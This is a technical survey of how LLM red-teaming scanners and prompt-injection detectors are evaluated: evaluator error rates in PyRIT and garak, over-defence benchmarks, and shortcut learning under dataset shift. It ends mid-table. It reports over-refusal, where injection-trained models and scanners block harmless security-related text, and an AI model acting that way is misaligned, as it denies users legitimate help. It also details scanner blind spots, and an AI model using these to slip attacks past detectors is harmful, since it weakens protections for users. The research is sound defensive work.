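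PyRIT ends a conversation as soon as the evaluator marks the attack as successful, as Song explains in *Scoring Scorers* (2026), an article from the PyRIT project. If that verdict is wrong, the attack stops too early. Grading the stored responses again can correct the verdict, but it can't recover the messages that PyRIT never sent.

### The 2024 comparison of four tools

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* was an early attempt to measure these errors. A team at Fujitsu tested garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, a Meta tool that concentrates on models that write code, using versions from the second half of 2024. They ran about 5,000 prompts against Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, then labelled over 1,000 responses by hand and compared these labels with the evaluators' verdicts.

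All four tools made notable errors, and garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. In garak's largest category, the reported attack success rate for Command R was 23%, with a margin of error of 26 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to 49%.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One static evaluator counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it missed a response in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another searched for a colon that the model had left out. Judges based on language models made subtler mistakes. One identified forbidden information in a response but still classed the response as a refusal because it also included one. Giskard's requirements model once produced a rule that the application must offer users a way to report problems, and the evaluator then marked a good refusal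 as a failure because it didn't mention one.

The researchers rated PyRIT's evaluators the most reliable, but that ranking is uncertain because several of the published margins look like misprints. One is 0.12% for a category of 41 prompts, where a single wrong verdict would be 2.4%. The broader finding doesn't depend on these entries, since each tool also has margins above 10 percentage points.

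The Fujitsu team proposed that a vulnerability scanner should not count as testing for a class of weakness if its evaluator's accuracy on that class is below a set threshold, no matter how many prompts the scanner sends. In a coverage table, that class would then count as untested for that scanner.

### Changing the evaluator in garak

Two years later, some of the same researchers checked whether a newer version of garak had the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They had each response judged twice, once by garak's own evaluator for that category, usually a set of rules, and once by the language model Grok 4.1, which was given a general description of a successful attack.

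In 22 of the 25 categories, the two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses, and in six categories they disagreed on more than half. In the "misleading" category, they disagreed on 97%. Evaluators choosing at random would disagree on only about half, so random error can't explain the 97% rate. The two were probably using nearly opposite definitions of success.

To estimate which evaluator was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in those 22 categories. garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The paper calls these figures accuracy, but GPT-5.2 is also a language model and might share some of Grok's mistakes. The first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7% of all responses, Grok's true accuracy is at least 82% and that of garak's evaluators is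 at most 79%, so Grok would still be ahead in the worst case, though perhaps not by much.

Rules did better than Grok in four categories. One was "leak replay", which tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data. The rules agreed with GPT-5.2 on 88% of responses in that category, while Grok agreed with it on 79%, perhaps because a program can search for the exact text. Replacing 17 of garak's evaluators with Grok gave slightly higher accuracy (89.9%) than replacing all of them (89.3%). Replacing just the worst few raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost about $15, while replacing all of them added $5.25.

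Erez and colleagues also report that an attack success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. They calculated this range from the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. It's a worst case, because it assumes every disagreement moves the rate the same way. In practice, an evaluator will count some failed attacks as successes and miss some real successes, and these errors partly cancel out.

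### What PyRIT and garak now publish

Developers of both tools now test their evaluators and publish the results. Microsoft's team had noticed that PyRIT's judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies as harmful and missed harmful content that included disclaimers and polite words. According to Song, the team spent months having people grade responses and now has several hundred examples. PyRIT shows an evaluator's measured accuracy beside the scan results if someone has tested that configuration. Changing the prompt, model or temperature creates a new configuration that needs its own test.

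Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* includes two evaluators that make opposite kinds of mistake. One uses GPT-4o to check whether a response is a refusal and counts everything else as a successful attack. The other uses GPT-4o to check whether the response meets a condition, such as the attacker's objective. Microsoft publishes the recall (also called sensitivity), precision and accuracy of both. These figures are consistent with a set of 395 responses, 191 of them successful attacks, and those counts can be used to calculate specificity, the share of failed attacks that an evaluator correctly counts as failures.

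| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity (calculated) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything except refusals | 96% | 72% | 76% | 0.85 |
| Asks about the objective | 70% | 92% | 89% | 0.78 |

The first evaluator has the better F1, but which one is more useful depends on the target. Suppose 10% of attacks on a model really succeed. The first evaluator would report an attack success rate of about 35%, because it counts 28% of the failed attacks as successes. The second would report about 15%.

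PyRIT can also grade the severity of a response from 0 to 1, and its grades are more accurate for some subjects than others. For violence, a GPT-4o judge was off by 0.16 on average. For software exploits, a judge of the same type was off by 0.34, and its agreement with people fell in the range that Microsoft calls weak.

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a similar programme. It ranks evaluators by F1 and calls anything above 0.8 "excellent". An example results file dated January 2026 gives the number of evaluators tested as 38. The developers haven't tested all of them, and some of the reference labels come from language models. The F1 tiers also have the weakness shown in the table above, since PyRIT's refusal-based judge would be "excellent" on garak's scale and would still turn a true rate of 10% into 35%. Someone choosing an evaluator for a well-defended application should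 look for high specificity first.

### Correcting a reported rate

A team that knows an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity can correct the attack success rate for its errors. The reported rate $q$ includes the successful attacks that the evaluator recognises and the failed ones that it wrongly counts. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)$$

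Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose a tool reports that 30% of attacks succeeded, and its evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 38%. In a test of 1,000 attacks, about 385 would have succeeded. The evaluator would have correctly counted 269 of them as successes and wrongly counted 31 of the 615 failures, giving the reported 300. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

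The result depends on how accurate the sensitivity and specificity figures are. If the specificity in this example were 0.90, the true rate would be 33%, and if the sensitivity were 0.60, it would be 45%. Teams usually have to estimate both from a limited number of hand-labelled responses, so they should give a range. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in either figure make the result useless.

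The formula also assumes that the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the responses being scored as for those used to test it. If PyRIT's refusal-based evaluator reported a rate of 20%, the formula would give a negative true rate, because the evaluator's errors alone should produce at least 28%. This would suggest that the target's responses differ from the ones Microsoft used to test the evaluator. The results for garak suggest correcting each attack category separately, because its evaluators' accuracy ranged from 2% in one category to 100% in another.

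An evaluator's errors can also depend on the target model. If an evaluator tends to miss harmful content surrounded by disclaimers, a model that adds disclaimers to everything will look safer than one that gives the same information without them. Applying one correction to both models won't remove this bias, so the team would have to label a sample of responses from each.

The same problem arises when a team measures a guardrail product by running a vulnerability scanner with the product off and then on. Suppose the true attack success rate falls from 38% to 10%. With the evaluator from the worked example, the reported rate falls from 30% to 11.5%, so the product looks less effective than it is. The error can be much larger if the evaluator looks for refusals. When the product blocks an attack, it replaces the model's answer with a standard message, and an evaluator that doesn't recognise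 this message as a refusal will count the blocked attack as a success.

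## False alarms on harmless text

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because its wording or form resembles an attack. For example, the word "ignore" is common in prompt injections, and it alone can make a scanner flag a phrase like "To ignore whitespace differences", which could come from any software manual. Over-defence mostly affects security documentation, messages that quote an attack to ask about it, and ordinary text in an unusual format.

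The whitespace phrase comes from *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which studied language models trained to resist injections. These models can make the same mistake as scanners. Models trained with one method, SecAlign, refused 3% to 7% of harmless samples that had words like "ignore" or "bypass" in everyday contexts. When the samples also contained security vocabulary, the models refused 45% to 65%. There were only 61 samples, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large.

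Quotations are harder still, because the text contains an attack and a scanner would have to distinguish an instruction being given from one only being mentioned. Corll collected 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking contests. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of them. Corll's own classifier flagged 51.9%, or 12.3% with a higher threshold.

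Ordinary test sets reveal few of these errors because few of their harmless texts resemble attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a scanner tested only on attacks and ordinary text may look strong while blocking realistic requests. Blocked requests never reach the model, so a company's security staff could find an assistant almost unusable even though the scanner's average false-positive rate is low. Over-defence therefore needs its own test set.

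### NotInject

Li and Liu (2024) built such a set, called NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The model checked the prompts, and then people reviewed every one. The topics include everyday questions, programming and fiction, and 84 prompts are in a multilingual category.

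The table shows how seven scanners did. The last two columns each average the results on two other benchmarks.

| Scanner | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
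| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Li and Liu emphasise that none of the existing open-source injection classifiers judged even 60% of NotInject correctly, not much better than random guessing. For Prompt Guard and deepset's classifier, this is weak evidence about the effect of trigger words, because both also flagged most of the other harmless prompts. The evidence is much clearer for ProtectAI's model, which flagged 14% of the other harmless prompts but 43% of NotInject. Its rate on NotInject rose from 24% for prompts with one trigger word to 54% for those with three.

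Llama Guard 3 has a nearly perfect score on NotInject, but it caught only 28% of the attacks. A scanner that never flags anything would get a perfect score, so a result on NotInject means little without the scanner's recall. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for newer classifiers of unsafe content. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the first group and 3.5% of the second. These rates are far below those of the early injection scanners, but they don't show whether the newer classifiers catch injections.

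Larger classifiers may also raise fewer false alarms. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), classifiers with at least 4 billion parameters flagged none of 50 harmless technical prompts containing words such as "password" and "override". With only 50 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%.

Li and Liu caution that NotInject may not capture the variety of real harmless text, and so may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

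### Teaching a scanner that words are harmless

Li and Liu also trained their own scanner, InjecGuard, to avoid the problem. They trained a DeBERTa model in the usual way, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of these tokens, then retrained the model from scratch with the sentences added to its training data. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly from 76.0% to 77.4%.

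Adding more sentences reduced false alarms but also made the scanner miss more attacks, although Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". With 500 added sentences, the scanner flagged 25% of NotInject and caught 81% of the attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7% and caught 71%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same test sets, so the published result is somewhat optimistic.

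A larger concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added training sentences and NotInject, using the same generation prompt, so the scanner may partly have learned what such sentences look like. On difficult harmless prompts from another benchmark, PINT, the retraining reduced false alarms by only about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%, compared with almost two thirds on NotInject.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) renamed the scanner PIGuard in *PIGuard*, the version of the paper published at the ACL conference. The 2024 paper already describes the new training method, and the two released scanners got identical scores in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Mozilla.ai nevertheless recommends PIGuard as an upgrade that adds this method on its documentation page *InjecGuard*.

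### CAPTURE

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) used harmless prompts tailored to applications in shopping, travel, films, stocks, Covid and Python programming. GPT-4o wrote a request on each topic, followed by a phrase containing a NotInject trigger word and a further safe instruction. ProtectAI's model flagged 27% of the Python prompts and 82% of the travel prompts, so a false-positive rate from one application may be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

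Some of the other results are hard to believe. In five of the six domains, InjecGuard reportedly flagged over 98% of the harmless prompts and missed over 98% of the attacks. To get nearly everything wrong, a scanner must separate the two groups almost perfectly, so swapped labels seem a more likely explanation than poor detection. The classifier Fmops flagged nothing, although it had flagged 94% of NotInject in the earlier paper. Kholkar and Ahuja don't explain either result.

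They also trained their own scanner, CaptureGuard, on prompts made the same way as the test prompts. It flagged at most 2% of CAPTURE's harmless prompts but 21% of NotInject's, even though its training prompts used NotInject's trigger words. InjecGuard flagged 13% of NotInject's prompts. As with InjecGuard, the training helped most on text produced the same way as the training examples.

### PIDS-Bench

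Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to measure missed attacks and over-defence together. Its main collection contains 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks, split into training, validation and test data. All variants of an original prompt stay in the same split. Five stress sets test particular weaknesses.

| Stress set | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related harmless prompts | 1,472 | 872 from public corpora and 600 written for the benchmark |
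| Reformatted prompts | 1,998 | 333 harmless prompts and 333 attacks, each in three formats |
| Specialist fields | 2,000 | Harmless texts and attacks in medicine, law, finance and code |
| Disguised attacks | 405 | Attacks with altered characters |
| Attack types | 2,297 | Similar numbers of six types of attack, plus harmless prompts |

The 872 public prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and two other corpora. Shire and Kim selected them by topic, such as security, system prompts or instruction design, and not by whether a scanner had flagged them. The 600 written prompts cover subjects like attack analysis and guardrail design, and were meant to be especially difficult.

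One reader checked 200 of the 1,472 prompts and found three that weren't clearly harmless. A second reader, who hadn't seen the first reader's labels, agreed on all but one. Both readers worked on the project, but a few mislabelled prompts couldn't explain the error rates that follow.

Shire and Kim trained three scanners, each five times with different random seeds, and tested four released ones without retraining them. The results below use the scanners' default settings or a threshold of 0.5.

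| Scanner | F1 on ordinary test data | Public prompts flagged | Written prompts flagged | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, in-house | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT, in-house | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| Word counts, in-house | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
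| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |

The in-house DeBERTa scanner flagged 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate on the public security-related prompts was about 25 times as high. An F1 of 0.988 does not show this difference. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does not show it either if the tester sets the threshold using ordinary text. By that measure, the scanner caught 98.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

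The word-count scanner's weights show where its errors come from. Words weighted heavily towards "attack" include "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines". Someone asking for help with a system prompt that resists hijacking would use several of these words, and the scanner gave one such request a score of 0.85. Vocabulary also causes false alarms with written rules, and the benchmark's small rule set flagged 23% of the security-related prompts. The neural scanners may rely on similar words, but Shire and Kim didn't examine their internals.

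Sentence structure matters too. Among the public prompts, the DeBERTa scanner flagged 59% of those with an instruction-like construction and 25% of the rest. One such construction is asking the model to act as someone, which people do for many harmless reasons.

The DeBERTa scanner flagged 81% of the harmless prompts that the researchers had put into unfamiliar forms. It flagged 72% of the versions placed inside JSON, a data format common in tool outputs, 80% of those surrounded with other text, and 92% of those given a prefix that looked like a system prompt. Nobody independently checked that the prompts kept their meaning, and the prefix is the most likely to have changed it. The original prompts were also security-related, so the 81% rate may not apply to ordinary JSON.

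Harmless text can cause false alarms even when it isn't about security. DistilBERT and the word-count scanner each flagged about a quarter of the legal texts, which came from European Court of Human Rights cases, but almost none of the medical texts. DistilBERT's rate on the legal texts varied greatly between training runs, so its figure is only a rough average.

### ProtectAI's model and Prompt Guard 2

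Shire and Kim argue that over-defence comes from training specifically on injections. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which they class as general safety models, flagged fewer security-related prompts than the in-house scanners did. But ProtectAI's model, which was trained on injections, doesn't fit this explanation. It flagged 8.3% of the public prompts, far fewer than Llama Guard 3 and within the margin of error of Prompt Guard 2.

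Combining the public and written prompts hides this. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of all 1,472 prompts, compared with 21.6% for ProtectAI's model, but its lead comes entirely from the 600 prompts written to be difficult. ProtectAI's model also caught 86% of the attacks in the ordinary test data, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%, though Meta designed it for jailbreaks and not for every kind of injection in the benchmark. On these results, a team whose users ask questions like those in the public corpora would probably prefer ProtectAI's model.

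### What changing the threshold can do

Shire and Kim tested thresholds from 0 to 1, in small steps, on their three in-house scanners. In all five training runs, no threshold let a scanner keep F1 on ordinary test data at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest share of these prompts flagged averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-count scanner.

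Small adjustments fail because of how DeBERTa scores prompts. In one training run, it gave 32% of all the security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9, and 63% a score of at most 0.1. Only about 5% fell in between, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, would have changed little. Rescaling the scores to make them better probabilities doesn't help either, because it keeps them in the same order, and the harmless prompts that scored higher than attacks still do.

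But the result depends on the demand for a high F1. Even with no false alarms, an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90%:

$$\frac{2r}{1+r} \geq 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \geq 0.905$$

There may be a usable threshold for a team that accepts lower recall. When the researchers chose thresholds using the stress set's own labels, they found one at which DistilBERT flagged no more than 5% of all 1,472 prompts and still caught 79% of the ordinary attacks. A real team wouldn't have those labels when choosing its threshold.

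ProtectAI's model wasn't part of this search. At its default threshold, it meets the 10% limit on the public prompts, but its F1 is only 0.904. Lowering the threshold to the best value on the validation data raised F1 to 0.929, still short of 0.95. It also raised the false alarm rate across all the security-related prompts from 21.6% to 32.2%.

### More harmless examples in training

Because adjusting the threshold couldn't solve the problem, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts containing security language to the training data and retrained both neural scanners. These prompts resembled those in the stress set, but no prompt appeared in both sets.

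| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| All security-related prompts flagged | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

Retraining almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but left DeBERTa's rate on the public ones unchanged. DistilBERT improved a little on the public prompts, but the change varied too much between training runs to be certain. The bottom row, where false alarms fall by half, does not show this difference between the two sets of prompts. F1 on ordinary test data stayed the same for both scanners, so it would not have shown the improvement on the written prompts or the lack of clear improvement on the public ones.

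Adding more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help. Shire and Kim tried 100, 200, 300 and 419 prompts, and the false alarm rate on the public prompts didn't fall steadily for either scanner. They didn't try adding harmless prompts from public corpora, which seems the most promising remedy.

### From a stress set to live traffic

Some of the false alarms in PIDS-Bench may be due to writing style. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased all the harmless training prompts taken from public corpora, whereas the stress set contains LMSYS prompts as people typed them. LMSYS also contributed no harmless training examples, while OpenAssistant and Dolly did. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the LMSYS prompts, 18% of the OpenAssistant prompts and 5% of the Dolly prompts. This would fit a scanner that is more likely to flag unfamiliar text, but the topics differ too, and nobody has separated the effects of unfamiliarity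 and topic. ProtectAI's low rate on the public prompts shows that the 31% rate isn't inevitable for a scanner trained on injections.

Paraphrasing affects the attacks as well. About a quarter of the ordinary test examples are model-written variants, which are easier to classify than the rest (DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on the variants and 0.983 on the others). All the prompts are single messages in English, and the attackers don't adjust their attacks after seeing what the scanner blocks. The high recall figures therefore don't show how well scanners would detect attacks from a determined attacker or in another language.

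Shire and Kim stress that their false-positive rates are not estimates for live traffic. If a share $s$ of an application's harmless requests are security-related, its overall false-positive rate is

$$f = s f_s + (1-s) f_o$$

where $f_s$ is the rate on security-related requests and $f_o$ the rate on ordinary ones. With DeBERTa's rates of 31.4% and 1.2%, an application where 1% of harmless requests concern security would block about 1.5% of all harmless requests. At a security help desk where half of them do, it would block about 16%. Even these figures assume that the application's users write like the people in the benchmark.

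## Why benchmark scores fail to carry over to new data

Suppose a developer trains a scanner on two datasets, one of attacks and one of ordinary emails. The scanner could get every answer right by checking whether a text looks like an email. If the developer sets aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, the score will be nearly perfect, because the test emails look like the training emails. But the scanner would miss an attack that arrives by email. This difference between the data a scanner was trained or tuned on and the data it later scans is called distribution shift.

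### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Public collections of attacks contain many shortcuts. Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* combines 18 datasets, two of which were nearly the same and were merged. Of the resulting 17, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so any feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also predicts the label. One of the attack datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a password, and Fomin put the same system prompt in front of all of them. A classifier that recognised this prompt could catch every attack in the dataset without using the rest of the text.

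Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset a text came from. Using a language model's activations, it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A scanner trained on the same activations could therefore use the dataset as a shortcut, but this result doesn't prove that it does. Biswas trained a similar classifier that separated his main set of attacks almost perfectly from each of his other sets. Yet the released scanners he tested easily caught the attacks in one of those other sets, which contained jailbreaks. A dataset can therefore be easy to tell apart from another without causing a scanner to fail.

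Biswas also built a scanner that seems to have learned a shortcut. He trained it on standalone prompts, and when he tested it on documents, it flagged nearly all the harmless ones. He concluded that it was detecting an unfamiliar kind of text, not injections, and left it out of the study.

### Copies, reused test data and conflicting labels

Near-duplicates can raise a score in a simpler way. If a dataset contains several copies of an attack and the developer splits it at random, some copies will probably land in the training data and others in the test. The scanner then only has to remember them. Testers can search for such pairs by cutting two texts into short pieces, $A$ and $B$, and calculating the share of pieces they have in common, known as the Jaccard similarity:

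$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Biswas counted two texts as near-duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.8. He found no near-duplicates between the three sources he checked, though 4.4% of the texts in one source had a near-duplicate within that source. Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had exact copies across datasets, and all of these texts were harmless.

Public test data can also end up in a scanner's training data. Outsiders often can't check this, because a company may release a scanner without listing the texts it was trained on. If a share $c$ of the test attacks was in the training data, and the scanner has a recall of $r_s$ on those and $r_n$ on new attacks, the test will report

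$$r = c\,r_s + (1-c)\,r_n$$

If 40% of a benchmark's attacks were in the scanner's training data, and the scanner catches 99% of those but only 50% of new ones, its reported recall will be about 70%.

A score can also fall because two datasets define an attack differently. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that an existing dataset had labelled as jailbreaks and kept only about 900. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get one particular piece of explicit content, whereas the researchers wanted jailbreaks that work with any harmful request. Even a scanner that had learned one definition well would score lower under the other.

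Biswas had a similar problem with BIPIA, a benchmark of hidden instructions. Some of its "attacks" ask for harmless things, such as a book recommendation, and he thought a scanner was arguably right to give these low scores. So he kept only the instructions that insert scams or misinformation, or that change how the model writes its answer. Fomin doesn't describe any such filter for BIPIA. He also counts direct requests for harmful content as attacks, though a scanner built for prompt injection could reasonably ignore them.

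### Training on all datasets but one

Developers often test a classifier by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they pool the texts from all datasets, divide them at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. Every dataset contributes texts to both training and testing, so shortcuts the classifier learns from a dataset in training still work in testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, developers instead train on all the datasets but one and test on that one, then repeat this for each dataset.

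Fomin compared the two methods on four language models, using about 105,000 texts, 47% of them attacks. His scanner was the activation probe described earlier.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with each dataset left out | Reported fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
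| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(For the smallest model, the two AUCs differ by 16.9 points, so one of the published figures is probably slightly off.)

On the Llama model, the chance that a random harmless text scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8% when the classifier was tested on datasets left out of its training. Some of this increase may come from how Fomin calculated the 8.8% figure. He pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets, but a differently trained classifier scored each one, and these classifiers may not use the same scale.

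The results for individual datasets don't have this problem. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on each dataset at a threshold of 0.5. For the six datasets that come with an official test set, the last column shows the accuracy on that test set when the dataset's other texts were part of the training data. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Texts | Share that are attacks | Accuracy, dataset left out | Accuracy, dataset included |
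|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% | |
| deepset | Injections and ordinary prompts | 546 | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and ordinary prompts | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and ordinary prompts | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| SafeGuard | Injections and ordinary prompts | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
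| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% | |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% | |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% | |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% | |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% | |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
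| yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% | |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% | |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% | |
| Enron | Business emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| OpenOrca | Ordinary instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% | |
| SoftAge | Prompts for prompt engineering | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% | |

Accuracy is the same as recall on datasets that contain only attacks, and one minus the false-positive rate on datasets that contain only harmless texts. The probe's 63.1% accuracy on BIPIA is well below the 95% that a scanner would get by flagging everything. Such a scanner would also beat the probe on WildJailbreak.

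When Fomin trained the probe without the Enron dataset, it flagged 17.4% of Enron's harmless emails. The obvious sources of email still in the training data were LLMail, where every text is an attack, and BIPIA, where almost all are. The probe may therefore have learned a shortcut, that emails tend to be attacks.

Datasets with only one kind of text explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Even with BIPIA excluded, accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on the datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts, where a classifier can't get the label from the dataset alone. The classifier may have learned how each dataset's attacks are written, or how that dataset defines an attack.

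A more flexible classifier didn't help on the Llama model. When Fomin replaced the probe's logistic regression with a small neural network, the AUC on held-out datasets fell from 0.912 to 0.841. Results also varied between language models. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none, although both had nearly perfect cross-validation scores.

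### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin then looked for the shortcuts themselves. Individual activations are hard to interpret, so he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any one text. The hope is that each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as role-play. He trained a logistic regression on these features, which gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$, and retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the feature's weight without dataset $i$, its retention is

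$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. When one dataset is left out of training, the weight stays around 1.8 for most datasets but drops to 0.1 for one of them. The feature's retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, so almost all of its weight depended on that one dataset. A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much, and a negative value means the feature changed from a sign of an attack to a sign of harmless text, or the reverse.

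Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on the Llama model and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Most of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on datasets that contain only attacks, six of them on Mosscap. Six of the 14 would have passed a simpler check, which requires a feature to be active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless texts.

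A feature with low retention may still be useful on new data. InjecAgent is the only one of the datasets built around injections in tool outputs, so a feature that recognised such injections could lose its weight when InjecAgent was left out, even though a scanner for agents should learn to recognise them.

Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, which should have improved the results if those features caused the poor performance. The average AUC on the datasets with both kinds of text barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. Results improved by 2.8 points on deepset and worsened by 2.4 on jayavibhav. He suggests that other features took over from the missing ones, and he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts in general, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and many of the remaining ones could carry the same information about a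 text's source.

He also tried seven standard remedies, with some tuning but no exhaustive search. The last one was on Gemma and the others on Llama.

| Remedy | Change in results with datasets left out, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
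| Give smaller datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless texts | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to making up the difference. The second remedy is the most informative because it made results worse overall, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The remedy raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. If so, removing the first also removes some of the second.

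### A threshold carried over to other datasets

Fomin could retrain his classifier for each test, but a team that installs a released scanner usually can't. It can only choose a threshold and hope that it works on new data. Biswas tested whether thresholds carry over, using ProtectAI's second classifier and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each scanner, he chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset from deepset, then applied it to all the other data.

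| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| deepset injections (263) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
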